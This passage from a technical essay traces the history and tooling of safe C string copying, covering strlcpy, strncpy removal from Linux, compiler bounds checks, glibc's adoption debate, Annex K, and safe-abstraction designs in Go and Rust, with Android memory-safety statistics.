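The change of tools removed a check that had been on by default. One annotated header covers every program that includes it, so the complaint on isopenbsdsecu.re that OpenBSD's code hardly used the annotation understates its reach. The loss was also easy to overlook, because a call that used to produce a warning now compiles without one, and a programmer who reads the annotated declaration may assume that the compiler still checks calls against it.

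Clang has a separate warning for strlcpy and strlcat, -Wstrlcpy-strlcat-size. In LLVM's tests, it flags sizes taken from the source string with sizeof or strlen. In most of those cases, the compiler also suggests using the destination's size, a correction that a programmer or coding agent can apply directly. The table compares this warning with the two versions of -Wbounded. In the examples, dst and test are 100-byte arrays, big is a 200-byte array, and string, src and p are pointers.

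| Call | -Wbounded in 2003 | -Wbounded in 2011 | Clang's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strlcpy(dst, big, sizeof(big))` | warns | warns | warns |
| `strlcpy(dst, src, strlen(src) + 1)` | silent | silent | warns |
| `strlcpy(test, string, sizeof(string))` | warns | silent | warns |
| `strlcpy(p, src, sizeof(p))` | warns | silent | silent |

For strlcpy alone, clang does better than the check it replaced in 2017. But it applies such warnings only to functions on a built-in list, whereas anyone could add OpenBSD's annotation to their own functions. Another clang warning, -Wfortify-source, compares sizes much as -Wbounded did. In LLVM's tests, it flags a strncpy call with a limit of 20 and an array of 10. Kinloch (2025), in *Add fortify warnings for `unistd.h`*, proposed extending it to read, getcwd, readlink and several other functions, and was still revising the patch in December 2025. Clang's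 old test for OpenBSD's annotation already declares read and readlink with the information such a check needs.

### Checks while the program runs

A size that isn't known during compilation may be known once the program is running. _FORTIFY_SOURCE, a build setting for gcc and clang, uses this to check calls to many standard functions. Florian Weimer explained the method in a 2017 article for Red Hat, using strlcpy and this mistake as his example:

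```
char buf1[50];
char buf[100];
strlcpy(buf1, source, sizeof(buf));
```

A header file replaces strlcpy with a small wrapper of the same name. At each call, the compiler works out the size of the destination, here 50 bytes, and the wrapper passes it to a checking function with the programmer's three arguments. When the program runs, that function compares the two sizes. The programmer gave a size of 100, which is larger than 50, so the function stops the program before copying anything. If the programmer's size is no larger than the destination, the function calls the real strlcpy. If the compiler can't determine the destination's size, it supplies the largest number that size_t can hold, so the check always passes.

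The program stops even if the source is short enough to fit in 50 bytes. Weimer chose this to expose the programmer's mistake, even though it sometimes halts a program that would have worked. The "Hey Wor" call passes because its size is too small rather than too large, and a check that looks only for writes outside the buffer can't find that bug.

The number of calls that can be checked depends on how often the compiler can work out a buffer's size. At levels 1 and 2 of _FORTIFY_SOURCE, the size must be a fixed number. At level 3, the compiler can also use a value that the program computes, such as the n in malloc(n), which allocates n bytes. MaskRay's *fortify source* cites a finding by Red Hat that level 3 improved fortification nearly fourfold. Each checked call adds a comparison, and level 3 also adds the work of keeping or computing the size.

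The standard wrappers work only in optimized builds with _FORTIFY_SOURCE switched on, and MaskRay notes that some projects override the user's choice and fix the level at 2. Weimer observed that most projects using strlcpy in 2017 carried their own copy, so a wrapper in a shared library would not have protected them, and each project would have needed a similar patch.

### Sizes in declarations and data structures

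Both compilers can report some overflows before the program runs. For example, copying "abcd" into a four-byte array always writes one byte too many, and gcc's -Wstringop-overflow warns about it. For functions outside its built-in knowledge, gcc has the access attribute, the closest successor to OpenBSD's annotation:

```
size_t strlcpy(char *dst, const char *src, size_t dstsize)
        __attribute__((access(write_only, 1, 3)));
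```

The attribute marks argument 1 as memory that the function writes to and argument 3 as its size. Oracle's *counted by attribute for pointers gcc16*, a 2026 article by gcc developers, reports that gcc loses this size information after inlining, which means copying a function's code into the place that calls it. Compilers often do this to speed up a program, and the article says that the loss prevents the attribute's adoption in real applications. Small helper functions are probably affected most, since compilers usually inline them.

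Much of the data in a C program is in structures, where a field often holds the length of a neighboring array. C has no standard way to state that the two belong together. GCC 15, released in April 2025, introduced an attribute for this, counted_by:

```
struct A {
        unsigned count;
        int buf[] __attribute__((counted_by(count)));
};
```

The empty brackets make buf a flexible array member, an array at the end of a structure whose length the program chooses when it allocates the memory. A test program in Zhao's *Improving GCC Buffer Overflow Detection for C Flexible Array Members* allocates ten elements and then writes to buf[12]. With GCC 14, the program runs without an error, even with the bounds sanitizer, an option that checks array indexes while the program runs. With the attribute and GCC 15, the sanitizer reports that index 12 is out of bounds. In another test, a program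 tries to fill an eight-byte array with ten bytes, and a checked version of the filling function stops it.

The attribute only gives existing checks a size they didn't have before, and those checks rely on the size being right. If the program never sets count, the sanitizer can report an error for a valid access. If the program sets count too high, or raises it later without enlarging the array, the sanitizer misses an overflow. Zhao suggests that future versions of gcc might warn about such mistakes.

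As with strlcpy, safety depends on a number that the programmer supplies. A companion function, __builtin_counted_by_ref, makes the number harder to forget. Programmers working on a large program can use it to write one allocation macro, a reusable piece of code that reserves the memory and sets the count at the same time.

When Zhao wrote, about 450 arrays in the Linux kernel had the counted_by attribute, and it had begun to catch overflows that earlier tools could not detect. GCC 16 extends counted_by to pointers inside structures, so it also covers arrays that a program allocates separately. The Linux kernel added a matching macro and first used it in version 7.0, once gcc and clang treated the attribute alike. In the October patch *compiler_types*, Cook (2025) still had to exclude pointers declared as `void *`, which C programmers use for data of any type. GCC 16 accepts these pointers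 and counts each element as one byte. But the count must still be a field in the same structure as the pointer, so the attribute cannot link the dst and dstsize arguments of strlcpy.

### Rejecting code without bounds

All these checks let a call through if the compiler can't find the buffer's size. A clang extension called -fbounds-safety reverses that rule. Apple engineers proposed it in LLVM's *RFC*, a request for comments. They give this function as an example:

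```
void fill_array_with_indices(int *__counted_by(count) p, size_t count) {
        for (size_t i = 0; i <= count; ++i)
                p[i] = i;
}
```

The loop runs one time too many because it uses `<=` instead of `<`. The annotation on `p` specifies that `p` points to `count` elements, so the compiler inserts a test before the write, and the program stops when `i` reaches `count`. If the programmer leaves the annotation out, the compiler treats `p` as a pointer to a single integer. It then reports an error for `p[i]` and suggests adding the annotation.

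Inside a function, most pointers need no annotation. The compiler turns each local pointer into a "wide pointer", which holds the address together with the upper and lower limits of the memory it may reach. It can't do the same for pointers in function arguments and structure fields, because existing compiled code expects an ordinary address there. Programmers have to annotate those pointers.

The compiler also keeps a pointer and its count consistent. Code that raises the count without changing the pointer either fails to compile or stops at run time, whereas gcc's counted_by doesn't catch that mistake. Under the same rules, if the first parameter of strlcpy were annotated with `__counted_by(dstsize)`, a call couldn't pass a 50-byte array with a size of 100. Rust and other memory-safe languages make comparable checks without such annotations, but -fbounds-safety is meant for C code that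 would take too long to rewrite.

Programmers can opt out with the annotation `__unsafe_indexable`, which makes a pointer a plain, unchecked C pointer. It is the default for system headers so that programs can use unconverted libraries, whose pointers therefore start out without bounds. The compiler treats a pointer to constant text differently, as a terminated string that the program may only step through one character at a time. To jump to an arbitrary position, the programmer must call a conversion function with "unsafe" in its name, which a reviewer can search for.

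Wide pointers take up to three times the memory of ordinary ones, and the run-time tests add code. Clang's *Implementation plans for -fbounds-safety* explains that the compiler emits a test for every access it can't prove safe, then relies on LLVM's optimizer to remove redundant tests. Developers also have to annotate old code, but they can do so gradually. The proposal reports that developers had adopted the extension on millions of lines of production C code, including in a consumer operating system. This is good evidence that large C projects can use it, although the report comes from the extension's designers and doesn't count the bugs prevented.

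Standard clang has lagged behind Apple's version. LLVM's *Add `-fexperimental-bounds-safety` CC1 and language option* added an internal switch for the extension but kept it out of the normal command-line options because most of the implementation was still missing. In spring 2026, LLVM's *Upstream API notes format for bounds-safety function parameters* noted that standard clang did not yet support `__counted_by` in function signatures. The example above needs that support, so a project using standard clang at that time could not protect its own functions this way.

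## Getting the old functions out of use

The compiler checks leave strcpy in the library, where it takes less typing than strlcpy. Programmers who learned it from a textbook or copy from older code nearby keep using it. To make the safe function the default, a project therefore has to retire the old one too. The project can convert existing calls, print a warning about new ones, ban the name, or delete the function.

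### Converting the calls

A text search finds every call to strcpy in a source tree, but each replacement needs the right buffer size and a decision about what to do with strings that don't fit. A 2002 message on a Debian mailing list expressed the fear that strlcpy would make security worse, because people would convert calls instead of paying attention to string lengths. The wrong sizes in OpenBSD's converted tree and the leak in the Linux kernel's cryptography code partly support that fear.

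Linux developers later converted calls in bulk more carefully. When Wolfram Sang replaced strlcpy with strscpy across the kernel in August 2022, he changed only calls that ignored the return value. These were the easiest to convert safely because the two functions' return values differ, while the remaining calls needed individual attention.

Once a codebase's old calls have been replaced, a person or coding agent who imitates the surrounding code has safer calls to copy. But new calls to the old functions can still get in. In January 2024, just as Linux developers were about to delete strlcpy, they found that the newly added file system bcachefs had introduced another call to it.

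### Warnings at link time

OpenBSD warns about new calls to the old functions, using messages stored in its compiled C library. The linker, which joins compiled files and libraries into a program, prints "warning: strcpy() is almost always misused, please use strlcpy()" when it finds a reference to strcpy, then continues linking. The library has similar messages for strcat and sprintf. Anyone who builds a program on OpenBSD sees these warnings without changing the program's code or settings. But the linker doesn't examine the buffer or the string, so it prints the same message for a correct call as for a dangerous one.

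People outside the project that issues such a warning may misread it. *Unsafe function warnings on OpenBSD* (English, 2009) reported 42 of these warnings in April 2009 from a build of Wine, which runs Windows programs on Unix-like systems. The functions appeared throughout Wine but most calls produced no warning, so English thought the 42 were probably worth checking. English likely misunderstood the warnings. The GNU linker normally prints such a message only once per function for each program or library it builds, and Wine consists of many separately linked parts, so the warnings did not single out 42 suspicious calls.

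Dmitry Timoshkov, a Wine developer, replied that if compiler developers "assume that all compiler users are idiots", their warnings belonged in the trash. Another developer, Vitaliy Margolen, added that strlcpy and strlcat were not portable. Timoshkov closed the report as invalid on April 16. He called the messages misleading and the phrase "almost always" funny, and said Wine's policy was to investigate each case separately.

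He had a point about the wording. An LWN reader had argued in 2003 that most uses of strcpy are probably correct, and a programmer who checks the first few warnings and finds nothing wrong is likely to ignore the rest. Margolen's objection was harder to answer, because glibc had no strlcpy in 2009, so Wine could not follow OpenBSD's advice on most Linux systems without adding its own copy.

### Bans and deletion

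A project can turn the warning into an error for its own code. With gcc, it can put these lines in a header that all its source files include:

```
#include <stdio.h>
#include <string.h>
#pragma GCC poison strcpy strcat sprintf
```

After the last line, any use of the three names stops the compilation. The system headers have to come first because they declare these functions. A macro defined before the ban can still use a banned name, so the project can provide an opt-out.

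The Linux kernel has a softer check in checkpatch, a script that examines proposed changes. In *checkpatch*, Perches made the script print "Prefer strscpy over strlcpy" whenever a line contains strlcpy followed by an opening parenthesis. When run on a new change, the script doesn't warn the change's author about old calls elsewhere in the kernel.

Deleting the function is stricter still, because no call to it will build anywhere, but someone first has to change every caller. When an LWN reader suggested in 2003 that glibc remove strcpy, another replied that this would cause huge problems with compatibility, portability and standards conformance. The second reader had agreed only with removing gets, which reads a line of input with no limit on its length, and the C standard did drop gets in 2011. A general-purpose C library has to keep strcpy for the programs that depend on it, so the most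 it can do is offer a better function alongside it.

### How strlcpy got into glibc

glibc took almost 23 years to do even that. After Drepper's refusal in 2000, a user called rmh filed a formal request on May 24, 2004. It became bug 178, *Please add strlcpy and strlcat (attached)*, and came with FreeBSD's code for both functions. The next day Roland McGrath replied for glibc that the report gave no justification and that "We don't consider them worthwhile." Someone apologized the same day for having overlooked the earlier discussion, and then nobody commented on the entry again until September 2014.

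In August 2014, Wheeler (2014) again argued for adding strlcpy and strlcat to glibc, in *Time to add strlcpy/strlcat FINALLY*. He noted that people had been describing their absence as a problem since 2000. Joseph Myers, a glibc developer, had said it would be reasonable to consider a good patch, and Florian Weimer of Red Hat began work on one in September. Eggert replied that strlcpy was rarely useful and that it would be better to keep leaving it out. If glibc did include it, he thought the manual should advise against using it in new code.

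David Miller, another participant, found this position contradictory. Since glibc had never had strlcpy, only new code could use glibc's version, and supplying the function would encourage people to keep using it. Weimer answered that he was thinking of existing programs. More than 60 source packages in Fedora, a Linux distribution, already defined their own strlcpy or strlcat, and many of those packages would never go away.

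The dispute eventually depended on whether POSIX would include strlcpy() and strlcat(). Its working group had left them out earlier, partly because the C committee was then discussing a rival set of functions that became Annex K. POSIX defers to the C standard where the two conflict, as msbrown recalls. Schouten raised the matter again in *Would it be worth investigating adding strlcpy(), strlcat(), wcslcpy() and wcslcat()?*. By then at least six systems had the functions: OpenBSD, FreeBSD, NetBSD, Solaris, Mac OS X and QNX. This time the group accepted them.

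In June 2022 Weimer posted a new patch, *Implement strlcpy and strlcat*, because POSIX was about to include the functions. glibc's developers decide by consensus, so he asked Eggert whether he still objected. Eggert conceded that a POSIX standard would strengthen the case for adding them, but he had just filed an objection with the POSIX group and asked the developers to wait for the result.

One proposal in that objection was to let strlcpy return any value at least as large as the buffer's size, instead of the string's full length, when the string doesn't fit. An attacker could then no longer slow a program down by making it read an enormous string to the end. A reply in the Austin Group's issue tracker, where the POSIX group records such requests, pointed out that snprintf and regerror also return the full length. OpenBSD's version of regerror uses strlcpy to get it.

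By April 2023 the group had closed Eggert's issue. Weimer (2023), in *strlcpy/strlcat/wcslcpy/wcscat implementation*, asked him whether he still had a "sustained objection". On April 8 Eggert agreed to withdraw it if the manual explained the dangers of truncation, the code was as simple as OpenBSD's, and the functions were visible only to programs that explicitly enabled them. "Compatibility with POSIX is more important than omitting a misguided API", he wrote, so long as the harm was limited to people who insisted on using it despite the warnings.

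Weimer added the functions on June 14, 2023, and they were released in glibc 2.38 (LWN, *GNU C Library 2.38 released*, 2023). The following year they entered the standard, POSIX.1-2024 (The Open Group, 2024). Eggert's last condition was not met, because glibc makes the functions visible by default. However, it may not declare them when a program is compiled in strict POSIX mode. In August 2026, Goergens's *string* proposed a patch to declare them in that mode too, since the standard now requires it.

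### What the delay cost

While glibc refused to add the functions, projects that used them carried their own copies. isopenbsdsecu.re lists SDL, GLib, ffmpeg and rsync among these projects. In 2002 Schemenauer wrote a new strlcpy for the Python interpreter (*Replace (most) strncpy calls w/ strlcpy*), believing that the BSD version's license required an unacceptable advertising notice. A year later, an LWN reader gave the same reason, and another replied that OpenBSD's strlcpy had no such clause.

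strlcpy is short, but programmers who rewrote it still made mistakes. In the comments on LWN's *strlcpy()* (2003), readers found that one posted version could write a byte past the end of the buffer, the fault strlcpy is supposed to prevent. Another version shortened the length to fit the buffer before returning it, so the caller could not detect truncation.

Even established versions of strlcat handled unusual cases differently, so a program's behavior could depend on which one it used. In January 2016 Zack Weinberg told the glibc list, in a message quoted in Russ Allbery's reply, that he had compared four implementations. If the destination had no terminator, three left it unchanged and returned a predictable value, but the fourth did not.

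Private copies also missed the run-time size checks described earlier. Weimer reported that the ones he had seen in Fedora bypassed _FORTIFY_SOURCE. Fedora also offered strlcpy in libbsd, a library of BSD functions, but that version lacked the checks too. The volunteer who had packaged libbsd wrote on LWN in September 2014 that he would gladly add them if someone pointed him to documentation or examples. He had made the same offer in a bug report nine months earlier and got no response. Weimer's patch for glibc includes the run-time check and adds gcc's access attribute to the functions' declarations.

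Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the delay caused. In May 2016 a skeptic on the glibc list, who suspected that adding the functions would be "security theater", asked how many of the bugs found in those 60-odd Fedora packages a shared version would have prevented. The question was fair, but the information was scattered across the distribution and there was no good way to collect it. The evidence shows that the delay produced duplicate code with inconsistent behavior and missing checks, but not how often attackers benefited.

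### How Linux deleted strlcpy and strncpy

The Linux kernel has its own string functions, so its developers didn't have to wait for glibc. In May 2003 Torvalds got fed up with strncpy and wrote a replacement called copy_string. He then agreed to follow OpenBSD and adopted strlcpy instead. Developers quickly began converting code, and LWN thought that strncpy might be gone by version 2.6.0, which came out that December, but it stayed in the kernel until 2026.

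Meanwhile, kernel developers had turned against strlcpy, largely because of how it handles unterminated source strings. Sang wanted to remove it entirely so that maintainers would no longer have to check, for each patch, that contributors had considered whether the source string could be trusted. LWN's *Ushering out strlcpy()* (2022) called it unclear whether the kernel could ever get rid of the function, since strncpy was still there almost 20 years after a similar decision.

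The kernel's developers needed less than two more years to finish the conversion. A reader of LWN pointed out that they had publicly listed it as a "good first issue", a label for tasks that suit newcomers. In January 2024, *strlcpy removal for v6.8-rc1* (Cook, 2024) converted the last call, the new one in bcachefs, and deleted the function. Torvalds noticed that the documentation and checkpatch still mentioned strlcpy and suggested removing those mentions too, but Cook had left them in on purpose, since they can still help a developer who brings in older code from outside the kernel.

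strncpy was harder to remove because programmers had used it for several different jobs. Techstrong.it describes the functions that replaced it:

| What the code needs | Replacement |
|---|---|
| a terminated string | strscpy |
| a terminated string, with the rest of the buffer filled | strscpy_pad |
| a fixed-width field that needs no terminator | strtomem_pad |
| a limited copy with explicit padding | memcpy_and_pad |
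| a copy of known length | memcpy |

For each call, a developer had to work out which of these the original author had meant. The work took six years and 362 commits by 70 contributors, according to *strncpy-removal updates for v7.2-rc1* (Cook, 2026). Justin Stitt made 211 of the commits.

The last call to strncpy was in code for BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. In March 2026 its maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, urged colleagues to ignore Cook's patch because the code wasn't broken. He called the campaign a "witch-hunt" and thought the proposed replacement was no better than strncpy. He wrote that he would deal with the matter once the function was about to be removed. The BPF change arrived in June. Cook sent the request to delete strncpy on June 18, and the kernel's merge notice followed a day later.

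Starovoitov was probably right about his own call, which copied a fixed 12-character name into a 16-byte field. Changing it fixed no bug. But as long as one correct call remained, strncpy had to stay available to everyone, including programmers who would misuse it. Once strncpy was gone, any new call to it would fail to build, so reviewers no longer had to look for such calls.

Neither campaign removed strcpy. As late as October 2025, Torvalds accepted a change, *Merge tag 'kcsan-20250929-v6.18-rc1'*, that replaced it with strscpy in one of the kernel's tests.

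### Microsoft's banned functions and Annex K

Microsoft also banned the old functions from its own code. Wheeler describes the list of banned functions, which he associates with Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist. It includes both strcpy and strncpy, because programs with many such calls tend to have buffer overflows. The list recommends the bounds-checked functions of Annex K and gives strlcpy and strlcat an honorable mention. Programmers outside Microsoft can still use strcpy. Microsoft's compiler warns them about it and suggests strcpy_s, but they can silence these warnings by defining _CRT_SECURE_NO_WARNINGS.

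Annex K dates from C11, the 2011 edition of the C standard. Its version of strcpy takes the size of the destination as the second argument:

```
errno_t strcpy_s(char *dst, rsize_t dstsize, const char *src);
```

If the string doesn't fit, strcpy_s leaves an empty string in the destination and calls an error handler, which can stop the program. This is a stronger default than strlcpy's because a programmer can't overlook the error if the program stops. quotemstr, the LWN reader who preferred Annex K, recommended its strncpy_s for strings that may legitimately be too long.

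Few C libraries adopted the functions. The annex is optional, so a library can conform to the standard without them. Another LWN reader asked whether he would have to write strcpy_s himself for most of his platforms. Many glibc developers disliked the error handler. A program has only one, so a library that installs its own also changes how errors are handled in the rest of the program. Ulrich Bayer did send glibc an implementation in 2013. It stalled because he posted no further updates in response to comments, according to a message in the glibc thread *Implement C11 annex K?* (2014).

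In *Field Experience With Annex K*, a 2015 review for the C standards committee, Carlos O'Donell and Martin Sebor found only a handful of implementations, which varied in completeness and in how closely they followed the standard. Microsoft's also differed from the standard, so code written for it might not work elsewhere. O'Donell and Sebor proposed removing the annex or marking it for removal. Annex K thus did little to spread safer functions, and the discussion of it had helped keep strlcpy out of POSIX.

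### Control over the callers

The people who succeeded in retiring a function could also edit the code that called it. The Linux kernel's code is kept in one tree, so Cook and Stitt could change other developers' calls or press them to do it. OpenBSD's developers could do the same in their own programs, but they could only send Wine a warning. Wine's developers had to decide whether following that advice would benefit them, and following it would have meant using functions that most of their users' systems lacked.

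Kernel developers already controlled the code in 2003, when they first expected strncpy to disappear, yet the function stayed in the kernel for another 23 years. They removed it only after a few people had spent years converting the calls with the goal of deleting the function. Starovoitov's reply suggests that this goal mattered because maintainers had little reason to change a working call until the deletion was certain.

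Programmers also need a replacement to be available on every system where their code has to build. The Annex K functions never were. Current Linux systems now provide strlcpy, but a program that supports glibc versions before 2.38 still needs a private copy or another method.

Kernel developers have continued to delete unsafe functions. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds retira funciones peligrosas del kernel Linux 7.4* that Torvalds prepared 48 patches in October to remove the unsafe variants of get_user and put_user, which move single values between the kernel and ordinary programs. The patches shorten the kernel by 801 lines.

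## Designs that remove a whole bug class

A project that has replaced every strcpy with strlcpy still relies on its programmers to pass a dstsize no larger than the buffer at every call. This is easy because sizeof(dst) is usually right, and compilers catch some of the mistakes. But the number of remaining mistakes grows with the code. If programmers pass too large a size in one call out of 1,000, a program with 10,000 calls contains about ten such mistakes, and one with 100,000 calls about a hundred. To end the bug class, the project needs an interface that doesn't require the caller to pass the size.

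### Safe abstractions

Kern calls an operation risky if the programmer has to ensure its safety precondition. By this definition, strlcpy and a function that runs any string it receives as a database query are both risky. Real programs can't do without risky operations, so Kern confines them to modules that he calls safe abstractions. Callers of such a module have no safety preconditions to meet, and the module's own code guarantees the preconditions of every risky operation inside it.

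The rest of the program then contains no risky operations, which the compiler or a static check can verify. Experts still have to read the safe abstractions and satisfy themselves that each one is safe with any input the rest of the program might pass to it. If they are right, the whole program is free of the bug class. How much they have to read depends on the number of abstractions, so a program can grow tenfold without needing more expert review.

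A design can remove a whole bug class only if nobody can slip a risky operation into ordinary code. In Rust, such operations need an "unsafe" block, and a library that starts with the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` can't contain one. For other languages, Kern recommends a build check that rejects risky calls and names the safe alternative in its error message. Experts control a central list of modules that are allowed exceptions. They read the whole module before approving it, because code elsewhere in the module may break an assumption the risky call depends on.

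Exceptions have to be rare, or the experts become a bottleneck. An organization's safe libraries therefore have to be good enough for almost everything its programmers want to do. According to Kern, a small team at Google maintains both the libraries and the checks for thousands of developers.

### A query type built from constants

Many programs send queries to a database as text in a language called SQL. This Go code looks up an invoice whose number, id, a user has typed into a web page:

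```go
q := "SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE id = " + id
rows, err := db.Query(q)
```

If the user types `17`, the database returns the total of invoice 17. If the user types `17 OR 1=1`, the condition is true for every invoice, so the database returns all their totals. This attack, called SQL injection, works because `db.Query` has an unstated precondition that no untrusted text has become part of the query. The function can't check this when it runs because a string doesn't record where its characters came from.

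Kern replaces the vague precondition with a stricter one that a compiler can check: the query must consist entirely of text from the program's own source code. A special type, TrustedSqlString, represents strings that meet it. The following package is a simplified version of his design:

```go
package safesql

import "database/sql"

type constant string                        // private to this package
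type TrustedSqlString struct{ s string }    // the field s is private too

func New(text constant) TrustedSqlString {
        return TrustedSqlString{string(text)}
}

func (q TrustedSqlString) Append(text constant) TrustedSqlString {
        return TrustedSqlString{q.s + string(text)}
}

type SafeDB struct{ db *sql.DB }

func (d *SafeDB) Query(q TrustedSqlString, args ...any) (*sql.Rows, error) {
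        return d.db.Query(q.s, args...)
}
```

Go automatically converts text written in the source code to the type "constant", but it doesn't convert a string variable. Other packages can't request the conversion, because the type's name is private. If db is now a SafeDB, the compiler treats these two calls differently:

```go
db.Query(safesql.New("SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE id = ?"), id)    // compiles
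db.Query(safesql.New("SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE id = " + id))    // does not compile
```

In the second call, adding the variable id turns the expression into an ordinary string, which New doesn't accept. The programmer has to pass id separately, as in the first call, where the question mark holds its place. The database then treats whatever the user typed as a value to compare with invoice numbers, never as SQL.

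A program can still vary its queries. It can append " ORDER BY total" if the user asks for a sorted list, because that text is also in the source code. Joining two pieces of source text always produces a string made only of source text, and Kern considers this argument sufficient without a formal proof. The type also solves the problem of preconditions that spread from a function to its callers. A helper that passes its argument into a query must declare that argument as a TrustedSqlString, so its callers can't overlook the requirement.

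Google has used this design for more than a decade across hundreds of applications, and Kern reports no SQL injection vulnerabilities in them. Similar types protect web pages against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser. Together, hundreds of web applications built this way have averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting per year. These are Google's own counts of reported vulnerabilities, without a comparison group. Still, SQL injection is among the most common serious flaws elsewhere, so a decade without a report is hard to attribute to luck.

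A programmer can bypass the type's protection without using a marked opt-out. Kern describes a function that looks up each character of an untrusted string in a table of one-character constants, then joins the constants into a TrustedSqlString. This code compiles and allows SQL injection again. Java code can also alter private fields through reflection, a feature for inspecting and changing objects while the program runs. Kern trusts Google's developers not to write such deliberate workarounds.

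### Arrays that carry their length

For memory errors, the safe abstraction is an array that knows its own size, such as Rust's vector. The following type works like the simplified vector that Kern presents. T stands for the type of the elements:

```rust
pub struct Vector<T> {
    start: *const T,    // address of the first element
    count: usize,       // number of elements
}

impl<T> Vector<T> {
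    pub fn at(&self, n: usize) -> &T {
        if n >= self.count {
            panic!("no element {n}");
        }
        unsafe { &*self.start.add(n) }
    }
}
```

The risky operation, in the unsafe block, reads memory n elements past the address in start. It runs only if n is less than the count, and n can't be negative because usize is unsigned. The read is safe only if start also points to at least count valid elements. Both fields are private, so in safe code only the vector's own methods can change them, and a single review of those methods covers every program that uses vectors.

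If the index is too large, the program panics, Rust's term for stopping with an error in a controlled way. A server can catch the panic, drop the request that caused it, and keep running. Programmers who expect bad indexes can call the `get` method instead, which returns `None` rather than panicking.

Functions can receive part or all of an array as a slice, which is an address together with a length. A copying function in Rust can therefore look like this:

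```rust
fn copy(dst: &mut [u8], src: &[u8]) {
    dst[..src.len()].copy_from_slice(src);
}
```

Unlike strlcpy, this function has no argument for the size of the destination, so callers can't pass the wrong size. If src has 12 bytes and dst has eight, the expression `dst[..12]` is out of bounds, and the program panics before it writes anything. For the settings path, a Rust programmer would more likely write `format!("{homedir}/.foorc")`, which allocates as much memory as the text needs and so avoids both the overflow and the truncated file name.

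The checks take time, but Kern considers the cost often negligible, and a loop that visits each element in turn doesn't need them.

Bounds checks cover only part of memory safety. A program can also keep an address after freeing the memory there, then read or overwrite whatever is stored there now, a bug called a use-after-free. Java and Go avoid it by freeing memory only once the program can no longer reach it. Rust's compiler instead works out how long each reference may be used and rejects code in which a reference could outlast its memory.

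### What happened on Android

Around 2019, Android's developers began to favor memory-safe languages for new code, chiefly Rust, Java and Kotlin. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Google, 2024). The share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, November 2025).

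Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, and the developers had left most of it alone apart from fixing bugs. The vulnerabilities declined anyway because they are concentrated in new code. Google describes their lifetimes, from the change that introduces a vulnerability to its discovery and repair, with an exponential distribution. If the average lifetime is L years, the share still present after t years is:

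```
share remaining = e^(-t/L)
```

If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, the figure Google used in a simulation, half are gone after about 1.7 years. After five years, about 14% (e^(-2)) remain, so the code has about 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than when it was new. With lifetimes from a study of open-source software, the factor is 3.4.

In Google's simulation, a codebase doubles every six years and its developers take ten years to move new work to safe languages. The total number of vulnerabilities falls even though the amount of unsafe code has grown, because old vulnerabilities are fixed faster than the declining amount of new unsafe code adds more. This is also a reason not to rewrite old code first, since its lines have the fewest bugs left. The reasoning holds only if developers keep finding and fixing the old bugs.

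These figures come from one project, with no comparable version of Android without Rust. Google was also making its existing C and C++ safer during those years, and suggests this as a reason the results were better than the simulation predicted. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell along with their share, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the falling share was not due only to researchers finding more bugs of other kinds. Google projected 36 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2024, based on 27 by September.

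The difference between languages is larger but less certain. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, which is about 5,000 times higher. Vander Stoep cautiously reports the ratio as "more than 1000x".

The Rust rate is uncertain because it is based on a single bug and much of the code is young. If bugs in the Rust code went unnoticed for 2.5 years on average, only a third of them would have been found after one year. Tripling the Rust figure to allow for this still leaves a ratio above 1,600. Developers also chose which components to write in Rust, and those components may have differed from the older C and C++ ones in ways that affect the number of bugs. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but only a very large bias could explain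 the whole difference.

Rust didn't slow Android's developers down either. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, made by overlapping groups of Google engineers. The Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and developers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

### A near miss in unsafe Rust

The one vulnerability in Android's Rust code was a buffer overflow, which slices are supposed to prevent. It was in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images. Google found it before any public release and assigned it CVE-2025-48530 so that the fix would get priority. The Hacker News (2025) lists its severity as 8.1 out of 10.

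Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would also have prevented attackers from exploiting the overflow. It puts inaccessible "guard pages" around large blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting data. Google's crash reports didn't clearly show that an overflow was responsible, which delayed the response. Google has since fixed the reports.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as Android's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. The likely reasons, according to Vander Stoep, are that an unsafe block leaves most of Rust's checks on, developers keep the risky code behind small interfaces, and reviewers look at these blocks with extra care. The last reason may not apply to code that an agent writes and nobody reads.

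### Bugs that these designs miss

The safe version of the invoice query has a serious flaw:

```go
db.Query(safesql.New("SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE id = ?"), id)
```

If a query selects an invoice by its number alone, any user who types someone else's invoice number gets that person's invoice. The query must also check the owner, or the program must check the user's permission first. The compiler can't detect the missing check, because a query without an owner is reasonable in other places, such as an accountant's monthly report. Whether the query is safe depends on who should see what, and that rule isn't a property of db.Query or any other single operation.

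Types can help a little. A library could require a value of a special type before it returns an invoice, and let only the permission check create that value. Programmers could no longer forget to call the check, but they could still write the wrong rule inside it.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* lists login tokens that can't be revoked and missing limits on login attempts among the flaws that recurred across several agents. A web framework could limit login attempts by default, but someone has to decide which other actions need a limit.

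Memory safety does not prevent the misuse of cryptography. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) examined 240 samples of Rust encryption code from three models. Only 23.3% compiled, and a specialized checker found vulnerabilities in 57% of those, or about 32 programs. CodeQL, a general-purpose analysis tool, found none of the real problems. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. One recurring mistake was reusing a nonce, a number that must never occur twice with the same key. Rust's compiler treats a nonce as ordinary bytes and accepts code that reuses one. An encryption library could prevent this mistake by generating the nonce itself.

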